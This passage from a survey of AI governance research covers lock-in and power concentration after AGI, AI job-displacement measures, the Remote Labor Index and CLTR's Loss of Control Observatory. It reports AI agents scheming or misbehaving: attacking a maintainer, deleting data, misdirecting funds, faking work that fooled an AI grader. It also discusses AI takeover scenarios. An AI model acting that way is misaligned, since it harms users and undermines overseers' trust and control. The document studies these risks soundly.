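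They answered that AI could design much better experiments and replace some with simulations. They also said that fast progress in mathematics and computing could raise the average across fields to a century's worth of progress, even if medicine made none. Averaging this way makes the claim easier to meet but also less alarming, since a century of progress in mathematics would not by itself give anyone a new weapon. They concluded that a century of progress in a decade was more likely than not once AI matches human researchers. That seems a reasonable bet for software, but less so for anything that has to be built or tested on people.

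### Decisions that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse agreed that some problems, including most work on nanotechnology, could wait while people concentrated on making AI do what they want. Superintelligent AI could then solve those problems. But a small group might use a less advanced AI to take over a country first. That group would then control superintelligence when it arrived, and nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power.

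Some opportunities also expire. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their posts for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may already be in place. Early rules can last a long time, too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.

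Their most interesting example is a bargain that states can make only while they do not know who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. A 20% chance of getting all the world's resources yields 20% of them on average, but most governments would probably prefer a guaranteed 20%. If the value of resources rises with their square root, for instance, and having all of them is worth 1, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. A state that knows it has won no longer faces the gamble, so it no longer has this reason to share.

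This is Dafoe's 2018 point about redistributing AI wealth, applied to political power. The bargain would be at least as hard to enforce as the Windfall Clause. MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted this but hoped AI could help make promises binding. The bargain also appeals less to a government that mainly wants to deny its rival power.

### How a regime could last for millions of years

Forethought now publishes the technical case for lock-in, which predates the organization. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers why governments have fallen in the past and how AGI could remove each cause. The last column of the table is partly an interpretation.

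| Why regimes change | What AGI could do about it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders die, and their successors disagree with them | AI does not age, and a stored AI can keep applying the founders' values | The founders may have specified their values badly |
| Soldiers and officials rebel | Loyal AI systems replace them | The AI may change its mind as it learns |
| Other states invade, or show people a better way to live | A world government or a single dominant power has no outside rivals | Somebody first has to become dominant |
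| New technology favours new values | A dominant regime can absorb the technology or ban it | A ban has to reach everyone |

Ageing may limit dictators' time in power less than it seems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. But those other ways largely depend on human soldiers and officials, so if loyal machines replaced them, ageing could be one of the few limits left. MacAskill later imagined a Stalin who could train an AI to imitate him closely and fill the army and the Politburo with copies of it.

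Storing values accurately is the easy part. If each copy of a file has a 1% chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents a local disaster from destroying them all. But the calculation assumes independent errors, and a mistake in the original, such as a flaw in a badly written constitution, would appear in every copy.

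Keeping an AI loyal is harder while it learns, because its values may shift as it comes to understand new situations in a changing world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggested resetting AI systems often and bringing back an untouched copy of the original to judge difficult cases. Several copies could each hear the evidence in a different order and then vote. A regime that still feared change could forbid philosophy or halt technological progress.

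They were confident that a dominant regime could store its values and defend itself, but less confident that it could secure lasting loyalty. They still thought it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. The regime would not need superhuman AI or an efficient way to control AI, because it could ban competing systems and take its time. But it would first have to become dominant, and they warned that if people fail to align AGI in time, the AI may rule instead.

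### Possible and likely

Most of *AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be feasible. People might still not want a system they could never change, or might fail to agree on one. MacAskill went further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to have lasting effects. His personal estimate, which did not come from a model, was that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover.

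Part of MacAskill's reasoning is that rulers do not need to secure their position forever at the start. A government might make itself safe for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then 40, and so on, which he called "lock-in escape velocity". As an invented example, a government with a 10% risk of collapse at every stage has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, but will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the government has an 81% chance of never falling. To have a chance of lasting forever, a government must therefore keep reducing the risk per stage even as the stages get longer. A long reign is not enough evidence that it can.

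Sceptics reply that the effects of almost any action wash out over time, with human extinction as the exception. History has been turbulent so far, but MacAskill compared it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but ends with the ball in one slot. He also disputed that extinction is such an exception. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thought another intelligent species would more likely than not evolve. Even if none did, he gave aliens about a 50% chance of eventually settling this part of the universe. Preventing human extinction would then mainly affect who lives here, rather than whether anyone does.

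He made a similar point about AI takeover, arguing that an AI that replaced humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who calls this bad for the distant future is already predicting which civilisation would be better. Some sceptics can fairly be called inconsistent on these grounds. But others can oppose a takeover because it could kill or disempower people alive now, without predicting anything about the distant future.

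Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of his argument's weakest points. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it mostly addresses whether an outcome could last. To improve the distant future deliberately, people also need to know which lasting outcome would be good. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that even a careful forecaster in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main challenges. If change is as rapid as they predict, forecasts of what follows it are less trustworthy.

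### One power, a bargain or continued rivalry

Forethought's essays describe three broad ways in which power could settle after AGI, although they don't set them side by side like this.

| | One dominant power | A bargain among several | Continued rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would make it last | Loyal AI and no outside rival | AI systems that enforce a treaty on every party | Defence that is much easier than attack |
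| Main attraction | It ends the race | It avoids war and leaves room for different values | Rulers still face competition |
| Main danger | One group's values govern everyone | The treaty outlasts any wish to keep it | Competitors give up safety and other things they value |

MacAskill expected one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest. Fast growth makes a small lead more valuable. If economies grow 3% a year, a country that is a year ahead is 3% richer than its rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought output could double every three months once robots can build factories and more robots. At that rate, a country that is a year ahead would be 16 times as rich as its rival.

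He worried most about a single dictator. He thought the people most likely to become dictators are unusually likely to be narcissistic or sadistic, and that a dictator never has to defend their moral views against critics. Dictatorship would not settle every detail of the future, because the dictator could still choose to give up power, but others would have to rely on that choice.

A bargain would need a way to check that every party's military AI obeyed the treaty. The bargain might begin with an international AGI project. In January 2026, Forethought published MacAskill's series on such projects, which includes a paper on AGI and world government, written with Rose Hadshar, and another on a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. He and Moorhouse had noted in 2025 that a single project eases the race but concentrates power. Davidson and colleagues faced the same trade-off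 in considering whether to merge one country's AI projects.

An international project could therefore become either a bargain or a dominant power, depending on who can physically control it. If all its computers were in one country, that country's government could seize them, leaving the other members with only their voting rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted data centres and the chip industry spread across democratic countries, which would make such a seizure harder. However, the project might still look much like a single dominant power to a country outside the alliance.

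Rivalry between powers might not prevent a permanent outcome either. If attackers could no longer conquer defenders, each power would keep whatever it held at that point. MacAskill thought this could happen in space.

### Who gets to space first

Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that a country or company that captured much more of it could outgrow all others without fighting. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared this with Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still benefits from that land.

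They thought other stars could follow surprisingly soon. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light towards each of 10 billion galaxies would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output. This is a theoretical minimum for acceleration alone, and the probes would also have to slow down and build something on arrival. If star systems are easy to defend, the first owners could keep them indefinitely, whether they got them by arriving first, buying them at auction or reaching an agreement.

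In November 2026, Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter presented a discussion between Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Tom Davidson about a nearer possibility, whether the United States could use its lead in launch capacity to "pull up the ladder" and keep rivals out of space. SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its large Starship rocket is in service. The United States would then have the first choice of scarce orbital slots and more chances to learn from failure. Eventually it could build with material from space instead of launching everything from Earth.

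Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, aiming lasers at them from the ground or attacking launch sites, so a country could have a large share of launches without controlling space. The discussion also covered the space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome, an American missile defence system. If they worked well enough to stop a retaliatory strike, they could undermine nuclear deterrence, much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had feared that better sensors might. Parrack expected the United States to build the capability to dominate space but not use it. That restraint would last only if each later president made the same choice.

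Davidson and Parrack also considered whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse had warned that authoritarian states might industrialise faster because they can save and reinvest more. If each country expects to lead in a different place, both have a reason to make a deal before finding out which lead matters more. The expected lead in space could therefore affect a bargain between the United States and China even without a space race.

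### Who would do the planning

MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted scientists, investors and voters to help the more responsible politicians and AI executives gain influence. They also suggested that the United States and its allies might build a lead large enough to let them slow down. Both ideas give more power to people who seem trustworthy before they have it, but a would-be dictator would also try to seem trustworthy.

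Preventing bad lock-in can also require much the same powers as imposing it. The dominant regime described in *AGI and Lock-in* watches for dangerous weapons, stops rivals from growing strong and controls who leaves for space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman pointed out that some stability may be necessary to protect democracy or human rights permanently. But MacAskill observed that leaving one's values unprotected could seem reckless to anybody who fears that their opponents will take over, including a fascist. Every side therefore has a reason to seize control to prevent the outcome it fears.

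Forethought's more modest proposals are meant to postpone decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested banning missions beyond the Solar System unless most of the world agrees, and limiting claims on space resources once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Such rules don't require anyone to know what the best future looks like, but someone has to enforce them. If the United States controls 99% of launches, it is the obvious candidate, and it could then decide when to lift a ban meant to stop anyone from claiming other star systems too early.

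## 2025 to 2026: Measuring who could be displaced by AI

GovAI and CAIS treat jobs and income partly as questions of power, because people whose labour nobody needs lose pay and bargaining power, and perhaps eventually political influence.

Suppose a clerk's work is worth $60,000 a year to her employer, and the best other job she could get pays $35,000. Any wage in between suits both of them, and if they split the difference she earns $47,500. Now suppose AI could do her job for $45,000. Her employer will not pay more than that, so an even split gives her $40,000, even though the employer has never used the AI. If the AI's price falls below $35,000, no wage suits both sides and she loses the job. Savings would let her turn down a bad offer and keep looking, but other displaced clerks would compete for the $35,000 job and push its pay down.

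### Who could cope with losing a job

Economists usually measure a job's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that AI could speed up. Exposure does not measure how badly a worker would suffer if the job disappeared. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, by GovAI researchers Manning and Aguirre (2026), estimates this with an index covering 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of the American workforce. The index gives equal weight to four components and draws on government surveys, a federal database of job skills and commercial data on local employment.

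| Component | What it measures | Earlier evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median wealth outside homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt | People with savings can search for longer after losing a job |
| Transferable skills | Similarity to the skills used in other occupations, especially large and growing ones | Ten points more transferability goes with 1–4% smaller losses of earnings |
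| Local job market | Density of workers in the places where members of the occupation live | Displaced Swedes in sparse areas lost substantially more than those in dense ones |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over | Displaced Americans aged 55–64 were 16 points less likely to find new work than those aged 35–44 |

There are 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, excluding legal, medical and executive ones, and their exposure score is 59%. The score counts tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time, with half weight for tasks that would also need extra software, so it does not mean that AI could do 59% of the job alone.

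To calculate an occupation's capacity to adapt, Manning and Aguirre measure each component in standard deviations from the average, reverse the sign for age, and average the results. To use invented scores, if secretaries scored −0.5 on savings, −0.1 on skills, −0.5 on their local job markets and −1.3 on age, their average would be −0.6. Manning and Aguirre then rank that average against every other occupation's, weighted by employment. Secretaries' actual score is 14, meaning that the average secretary has more capacity to adapt than only 14% of American workers.

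Averaging lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another. A secretary in New York scores higher because her local job market is dense, but that doesn't help her cover rent while she looks for work. Manning and Aguirre chose equal weights for simplicity, and their main findings largely held when they built the index differently.

Workers who are more exposed to AI also tend to have more capacity to adapt to losing their jobs, with a correlation of 0.5, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (2026), which Manning and Aguirre wrote with Mark Muro and Shriya Methkupally for the Brookings Institution. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity, such as marketing managers and financial analysts. But 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the top quarter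 for exposure and the bottom quarter for capacity. Most of them are secretaries or clerks, and 86% are women. These workers make up the largest share of local employment in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many administrative staff.

A small change in method could move the total of 6.1 million workers substantially, by millions, because general office clerks (22), medical secretaries (23) and insurance sales agents (24) score just under the cut-off of 25 and together make up 3.8 million of the total. In a later version, published as a book chapter, Manning and Aguirre covered 300 occupations and found only 3.3 million vulnerable workers, or 2.5% of the workforce. Clerical and administrative staff are still the most vulnerable group in that version, so policymakers can rely more on the findings about which workers are vulnerable than on how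 many there are.

The index describes occupations, so it misses individual exceptions such as a secretary with rich parents or a marketing manager deep in debt. It also relies on evidence from earlier job losses, when most other occupations were still hiring. If AI displaced people from many occupations at once, a clerk's skills might transfer mainly to jobs that were disappearing too. Neither exposure nor capacity to adapt measures what workers want. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) argues that measures that omit workers' preferences will overestimate displacement in fields where workers keep control over how they do their jobs.

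### How much freelance work AI can finish

CAIS and Scale AI tested what AI can finish by itself, whereas exposure scores are estimates of what it could help with. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects, most from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project includes a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the product a professional delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000. One project is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company that fits a recorded voiceover. Others involve architecture, video games, product design or data analysis.

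An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper work. Agents did best at sound editing, logos, written reports and simple interactive charts. Elsewhere they often failed in ways any client would notice. One delivered eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes, and some drew a house that looked different from one view to the next.

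Mazeika and colleagues reported that their graders agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the grading was reliable, because almost all the agents' work failed, and two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The agreement rate will become more informative as agents produce more borderline work.

The rates rose quickly in 2026. The table shows the first leader and the three models reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

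| Agent or model | Automation rate | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | $150 |

In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) reported a *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* score of 16.1% for Fable 5 in early July, but the CAIS and Scale Labs leaderboards both show 15.8%.

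Better models account for only part of the increase. The 2026 models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or reached the spending limit. CAIS had a sensible reason for these changes, which was to keep a poor set-up from hiding what a model could do, but they make 15.8% and 2.5% hard to compare directly. Fable 5's spending limit was also close to the $200 that a client paid for the median project, so replacing the freelancer might save little on small jobs.

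CAIS also tried to replace the human graders with an AI grader. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human graders did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A grader could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, which AI agents still do badly.

The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, collaborating with a team or using one's hands, and its projects come from only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham (2026) pointed out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

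The test can also understate AI's effect. If an AI's draft lets an illustrator finish a job in two hours instead of ten, the test still counts the draft as a failure, even though the client now needs only a fifth of the illustrator's time. Some clients would also accept slightly worse work at a much lower price. An AI can therefore weaken freelancers' bargaining position long before it passes the test.

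### What has happened to jobs

The best recent evidence on employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of American firms that use the payroll company ADP and employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in total. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the same exposure ratings as Manning and Aguirre.

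They found no widespread displacement. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and they come mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

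Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Critics responded to their first version in 2025 with other explanations, and economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Interest rates now look less convincing as a full explanation, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Other objections are harder to dismiss, including that the gap shrinks after controlling for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller difference. The effect of controlling for education is especially hard to interpret, because AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn at university.

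GovAI's index doesn't account well for this evidence. Manning and Aguirre asked how people would manage after losing a job, but most of the young people behind the 19% gap were probably never hired. The index also treats age as a weakness only when an occupation has a high share of older workers, although Manning and Aguirre cite research suggesting that displacement harms both younger and older workers. As a result, web developers score 97 out of 100 for capacity to adapt, but that score doesn't measure a graduate's chances of getting a first job as one.

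AI finishing whole projects alone also does not easily explain the gap, which had already reached 15% three months before Mazeika and colleagues found that no agent could complete more than 2.5% of the projects in their index. That index excludes customer service and much programming, where AI may have replaced more labour. But if AI caused the gap, it more likely did so by helping experienced staff do tasks they used to give to juniors. Base pay has not diverged in the same way, although the example of the clerk would predict lower wages. Employers may find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut its pay.

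### Acting before the losses are visible

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objected that the Windfall Clause, the 2020 plan for sharing enormous AI profits, takes effect only after AI has caused an extreme concentration of wealth. Saffron Huang, who co-founded the project and now works at Anthropic, and GovAI's Sam Manning argued for an alternative, predistribution, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. Predistribution gives people a share in producing AI's wealth early instead of taxing the winners later.

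They want to act quickly mainly because people could lose bargaining power by waiting. In a passage quoted in the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Solving AI-Driven Inequality Through the Predistribution of Wealth*, they warn that governments may not be willing to introduce a universal basic income until labour markets collapse. By then, the people who depended on it would have little power to keep it adequate or prevent its withdrawal. An early basic income could do more, because people could spend it on skills and technology while those still improved their prospects.

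Ownership is another option. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* describes universal basic capital, under which a government gives people assets such as shares in AI companies, and sovereign wealth funds, under which the government owns the assets and pays out the dividends. Shares would probably give people a firmer claim than a payment that parliament votes on each year. But today's share prices already include investors' hopes for AI, so buying early is a bargain only if AI does even better than they expect. Buying early works more like insurance, since the returns are highest if AI leaves workers much worse off.

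A national scheme would still leave out people in countries without leading AI companies. In an interview with Lawfare, Manning discussed ways to share the benefits internationally, including access to AI models and other resources, and why governments might choose one over another.

The argument for waiting is that AI's effects are uncertain. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, expect major changes but call their nature, timing and size highly uncertain, so they compare policies across several scenarios. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) likewise matches different policies to different phases. A policy framework from Anthropic combines early preparation with tiers of stronger measures, and leaves what to do if work no longer provides an income to the tier for the greatest disruption.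 Because Anthropic sells AI, it has an interest in when the expensive tiers begin.

Waiting to act requires a signal for when to start, and the payroll data show how hard it is to choose one. A policy triggered by total employment would not have started by June 2026, while one triggered by the gap for young workers might already have started, perhaps in response to something other than AI. Manning (2025) had recommended more reporting on how businesses use advanced AI, including whether they use it to automate work, and quarterly official figures on which occupations people move between. These data would be useful under either strategy and would cost far less than a basic income.

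Governments could also pass a law now that would start payments automatically if agreed measures of displacement cross a threshold. Workers would negotiate the terms while employers still needed them, and taxpayers would owe nothing if the job losses never came. But a later government could repeal the law just as payments were due to begin, when the workers it protected would be least able to object.

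## 2023 to 2026: CLTR's advice to government and its incident counts

CLTR advises ministers who accept that AI may shift income or power but still have to decide what to do about it, and when. In August 2023, before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, CLTR published a guide for them, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, with a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) examined what could go wrong at each stage of an AI system's life, from design to long-term use. They wanted governments to act at the stage where a risk first arises, which should prevent more harm and hinder fewer useful products.

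### The 2023 framework

Janjeva and colleagues set policymakers three goals: to find out what developers are building and how it affects people, promote good practice, and use incentives and law to make companies follow it. The table shows the risks at each stage, with an example measure for each goal.

| Stage | Risks | Visibility | Good practice | Incentives and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | Loss of privacy, weak security, environmental damage, dangerous or misaligned capabilities | Developers report on their models to government | Standards for safety tests | Registration or licences for developers |
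| Deployment and use | Accidents, malicious use, too much tolerance for error | A shared record of incidents | Checks before release and monitoring after it | "Red lines" that keep autonomous agents out of uses such as the nuclear deterrent |
| Long-term diffusion | Job losses, discrimination, unreliable information, international instability, concentrated wealth and power | Statistics on displaced workers | Watermarks on AI-generated content | Public computing power, a windfall clause |

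Tolerance for error is the least familiar of these risks. An algorithm that makes shoppers 5–10% more likely to buy something is good enough for advertising, because a poorly targeted ad does shoppers no harm. If a council used a similar algorithm to allocate services, the same rate of mistakes could deny people the social care they need.

The third stage largely overlaps with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk. Janjeva and colleagues also worried that officials who routinely delegate decisions to AI may lose the judgement they would need in an emergency.

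The briefing's tables contain 25 measures, nine of them for the third stage. Three of those nine only gather information, about displaced workers, progress in other countries and public opinion. Janjeva and colleagues did not try to quantify or compare the risks, so a department that could adopt only a few of the measures would get little help in choosing between them.

### Concentrated power at each stage

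Janjeva and colleagues classed the concentration of wealth and power as a long-term risk, but the cycle they described begins when models are trained. A company with a lot of money buys the most computing power and collects the most data, so it builds the best model. That model attracts the most users, and their data help improve the next one.

Universities can seldom afford to compete with companies in training models, so companies decide what gets built. Janjeva and colleagues suggested that Britain first require whoever trains the most advanced language models to register, and perhaps later to hold a licence. A register would at least show the government which companies matter most. Licensing could strengthen those companies, however, because large firms can meet the requirements more easily than small ones.

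When the leading companies deploy their systems, they gain customers and learn things about those systems that regulators don't know. Incident reports would give regulators some of this information, and liability law would make companies pay for some of the harm they cause. Neither would stop a company that causes little direct harm from becoming dominant.

Over the longer term, commercial power can become political power. Janjeva and colleagues thought this imbalance arguably explained why governments found it easier to welcome voluntary commitments from AI companies than to regulate them. They proposed publicly funded computing power, so that fewer of the most powerful models would belong to a handful of companies, and a windfall clause like the one O'Keefe and colleagues designed in 2020. Public computing power would have most of its effect at the training stage, where the cycle begins,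 but Britain would have to keep funding it even when budgets were cut. Britain would find it harder to impose the windfall clause, because most leading developers are American.

Janjeva and colleagues also suggested, as a long-term measure, exempting AI developers from some competition law so that they could cooperate on safety. This could make concentration worse, because companies that meet to discuss safety could also use those meetings to limit competition. Such an exemption would therefore need to be narrow.

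### The Loss of Control Observatory

The 2023 briefing recommended systematically collecting AI incidents, and CLTR later built such a collection, the Loss of Control Observatory, with government funding from AISI. The Observatory looks for scheming, which CLTR defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals (goals that differ from what an AI system's users or developers intend). It also records "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert.

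Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) reported its first results, for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, in *Scheming in the wild*. Their evidence came from screenshots of conversations with AI systems, or links to them, that people shared on the social network X. They searched for posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting scheming or alarm, and used a cheap language model to discard the irrelevant ones. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the rest from 0 to 9.

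To count as an incident, a post needed a score of at least 5, which meant that it gave clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and that an ordinary mistake was a less plausible explanation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues left out research experiments and counted posts about the same event as one incident.

| Step | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
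| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

About three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. The one incident that scored 8 involved an AI agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair, but one coding agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work. Another agent, in charge of a cryptocurrency fund, sent about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accepted that incompetence might explain the more serious cases better than scheming does. They found no catastrophic incidents.

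### A fivefold rise

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. CLTR's statistical tests indicate that chance day-to-day variation is very unlikely to explain the rise, but they cannot distinguish between worse behaviour, wider use of AI and more enthusiastic reporting.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore compared the rise in incidents with two measures of attention. Posts that combined AI with any negative reaction increased 1.3-fold, and posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold. Incidents as a share of those that passed the screening nearly tripled, from 0.21% to 0.61%, so growth in discussion does not explain the whole rise.

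Neither comparison adjusts for how much people used AI agents. The incident count depends on the amount of use, the share of uses in which something goes wrong, and the chance that somebody posts good evidence of it. If the chance of such a post rose 1.7-fold, in line with the screened posts, the rate of misbehaviour would have changed as follows. The growth rates for use are invented.

| Growth in use of AI agents | Implied change in misbehaviour per use |
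|---|---|
| None | 2.9 times as high |
| Twofold | 1.4 times as high |
| Threefold | About the same |
| Fourfold | 28% lower |

A threefold increase in use is plausible, because several popular agent products came out during those five months. People may also have given agents riskier jobs. One expert quoted by Common Dreams thought exaggerated marketing would encourage this. But the growth in screened posts may partly reflect worse behaviour. If so, dividing by 1.7 removes some of the effect the Observatory is trying to measure.

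Scoring errors are another concern. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared Claude's scores with those of two human reviewers on 52 posts, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.77 between Claude and the reviewers' consensus, and 0.70 between the two reviewers. But the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include every kind of behaviour they had identified, whereas only about one in 200 of the screened posts passed. If Claude wrongly passed 0.1% of the posts that should have failed, about 180 of the 895 reports would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts is far too small to reveal such a low error rate. The number of mistakes would probably grow with the number of posts screened, so they could inflate the total without producing a fivefold rise.

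Merging duplicates was also difficult. One story about an agent that deleted a user's emails accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Counting it once removes the duplicates, but such a popular story may also prompt other people to share similar experiences. The researchers also counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although two were follow-ups to earlier ones and another was a round-up. This mistake has little effect on the total of 698 incidents.

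Later figures suggest that the increase did not continue steadily. The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The 32 days to 12 March had already produced 319 incidents, although The News International's headline, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), presents July as a record. If the method stayed the same, the monthly count had fallen to roughly half the March level by June before recovering in July.

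### Uses and limits of public reports

Even a few authentic public reports can show that scheming happens outside the laboratory, whatever its true frequency. Many earlier examples came from experiments in which researchers had set up unusual situations, and critics could reasonably ask whether ordinary users would ever see anything similar. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can verify every report, but regulators can use a sudden cluster to decide what to investigate.

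Speed is another advantage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues noted that European law gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious AI incident, but an emergency team may need to know within hours. Databases built from news stories also miss technical incidents that journalists find dull. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one such database, which covers all of July's incidents in a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

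Public reports cannot show how often AI agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many times they behaved well. The reports are also a poor basis for ranking companies, since a popular product will attract more complaints than an obscure one with the same faults. Most people who report incidents are software developers, so the Observatory probably records few incidents from hospitals or government offices. Confidentiality rules keep many companies' incidents off X. The Observatory probably would not count the July attack on Hugging Face, because it began in a test.

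AI companies could fill some of these gaps from their own records. To turn incident counts into a rate, they would have to publish how much people use their agents as well as what goes wrong.

### Emergency powers

CLTR has also argued that Britain is badly prepared for an AI emergency. In September 2025, it reported that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and depended heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by a law firm. In August 2026, the Observatory's researchers called for a legal duty on companies to monitor and report serious incidents, and for emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily, according to the Croatian news site Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*.

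The government has done more to study the danger than to acquire the emergency powers CLTR wants. It funds the Observatory. The technology department also includes loss-of-control scenarios in its register of AI risks, the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk, a category for medium- and long-term challenges. That category suits job losses or a gradual concentration of power better than the sudden crisis CLTR wants those powers for. When an MP asked in February how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control, the technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in March that many experts take the possibility seriously and cited AISI's research (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

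A government with emergency powers to switch off an AI service in a crisis could also switch off one that its opponents depend on. Davidson and colleagues had warned that a head of state might use a crisis to seize power. Parliament could reduce this danger by putting a short time limit on any restriction and requiring parliamentary approval to extend it. Settling those limits before an emergency would be safer, because ministers have less reason to resist them then.

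CLTR's most prominent work has moved away from slow societal risks. These made up five of the twelve risks in the 2023 briefing, whereas the 2025 report and the Observatory deal mainly with emergencies and misbehaving systems. The shift is partly due to the evidence available. An agent that deletes a database leaves a record that its owner can post online, but if an agent following instructions takes over a decision that an official used to make, the Observatory has no incident to count, even if the change is permanent.

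## 2026: Defining and estimating extreme power concentration

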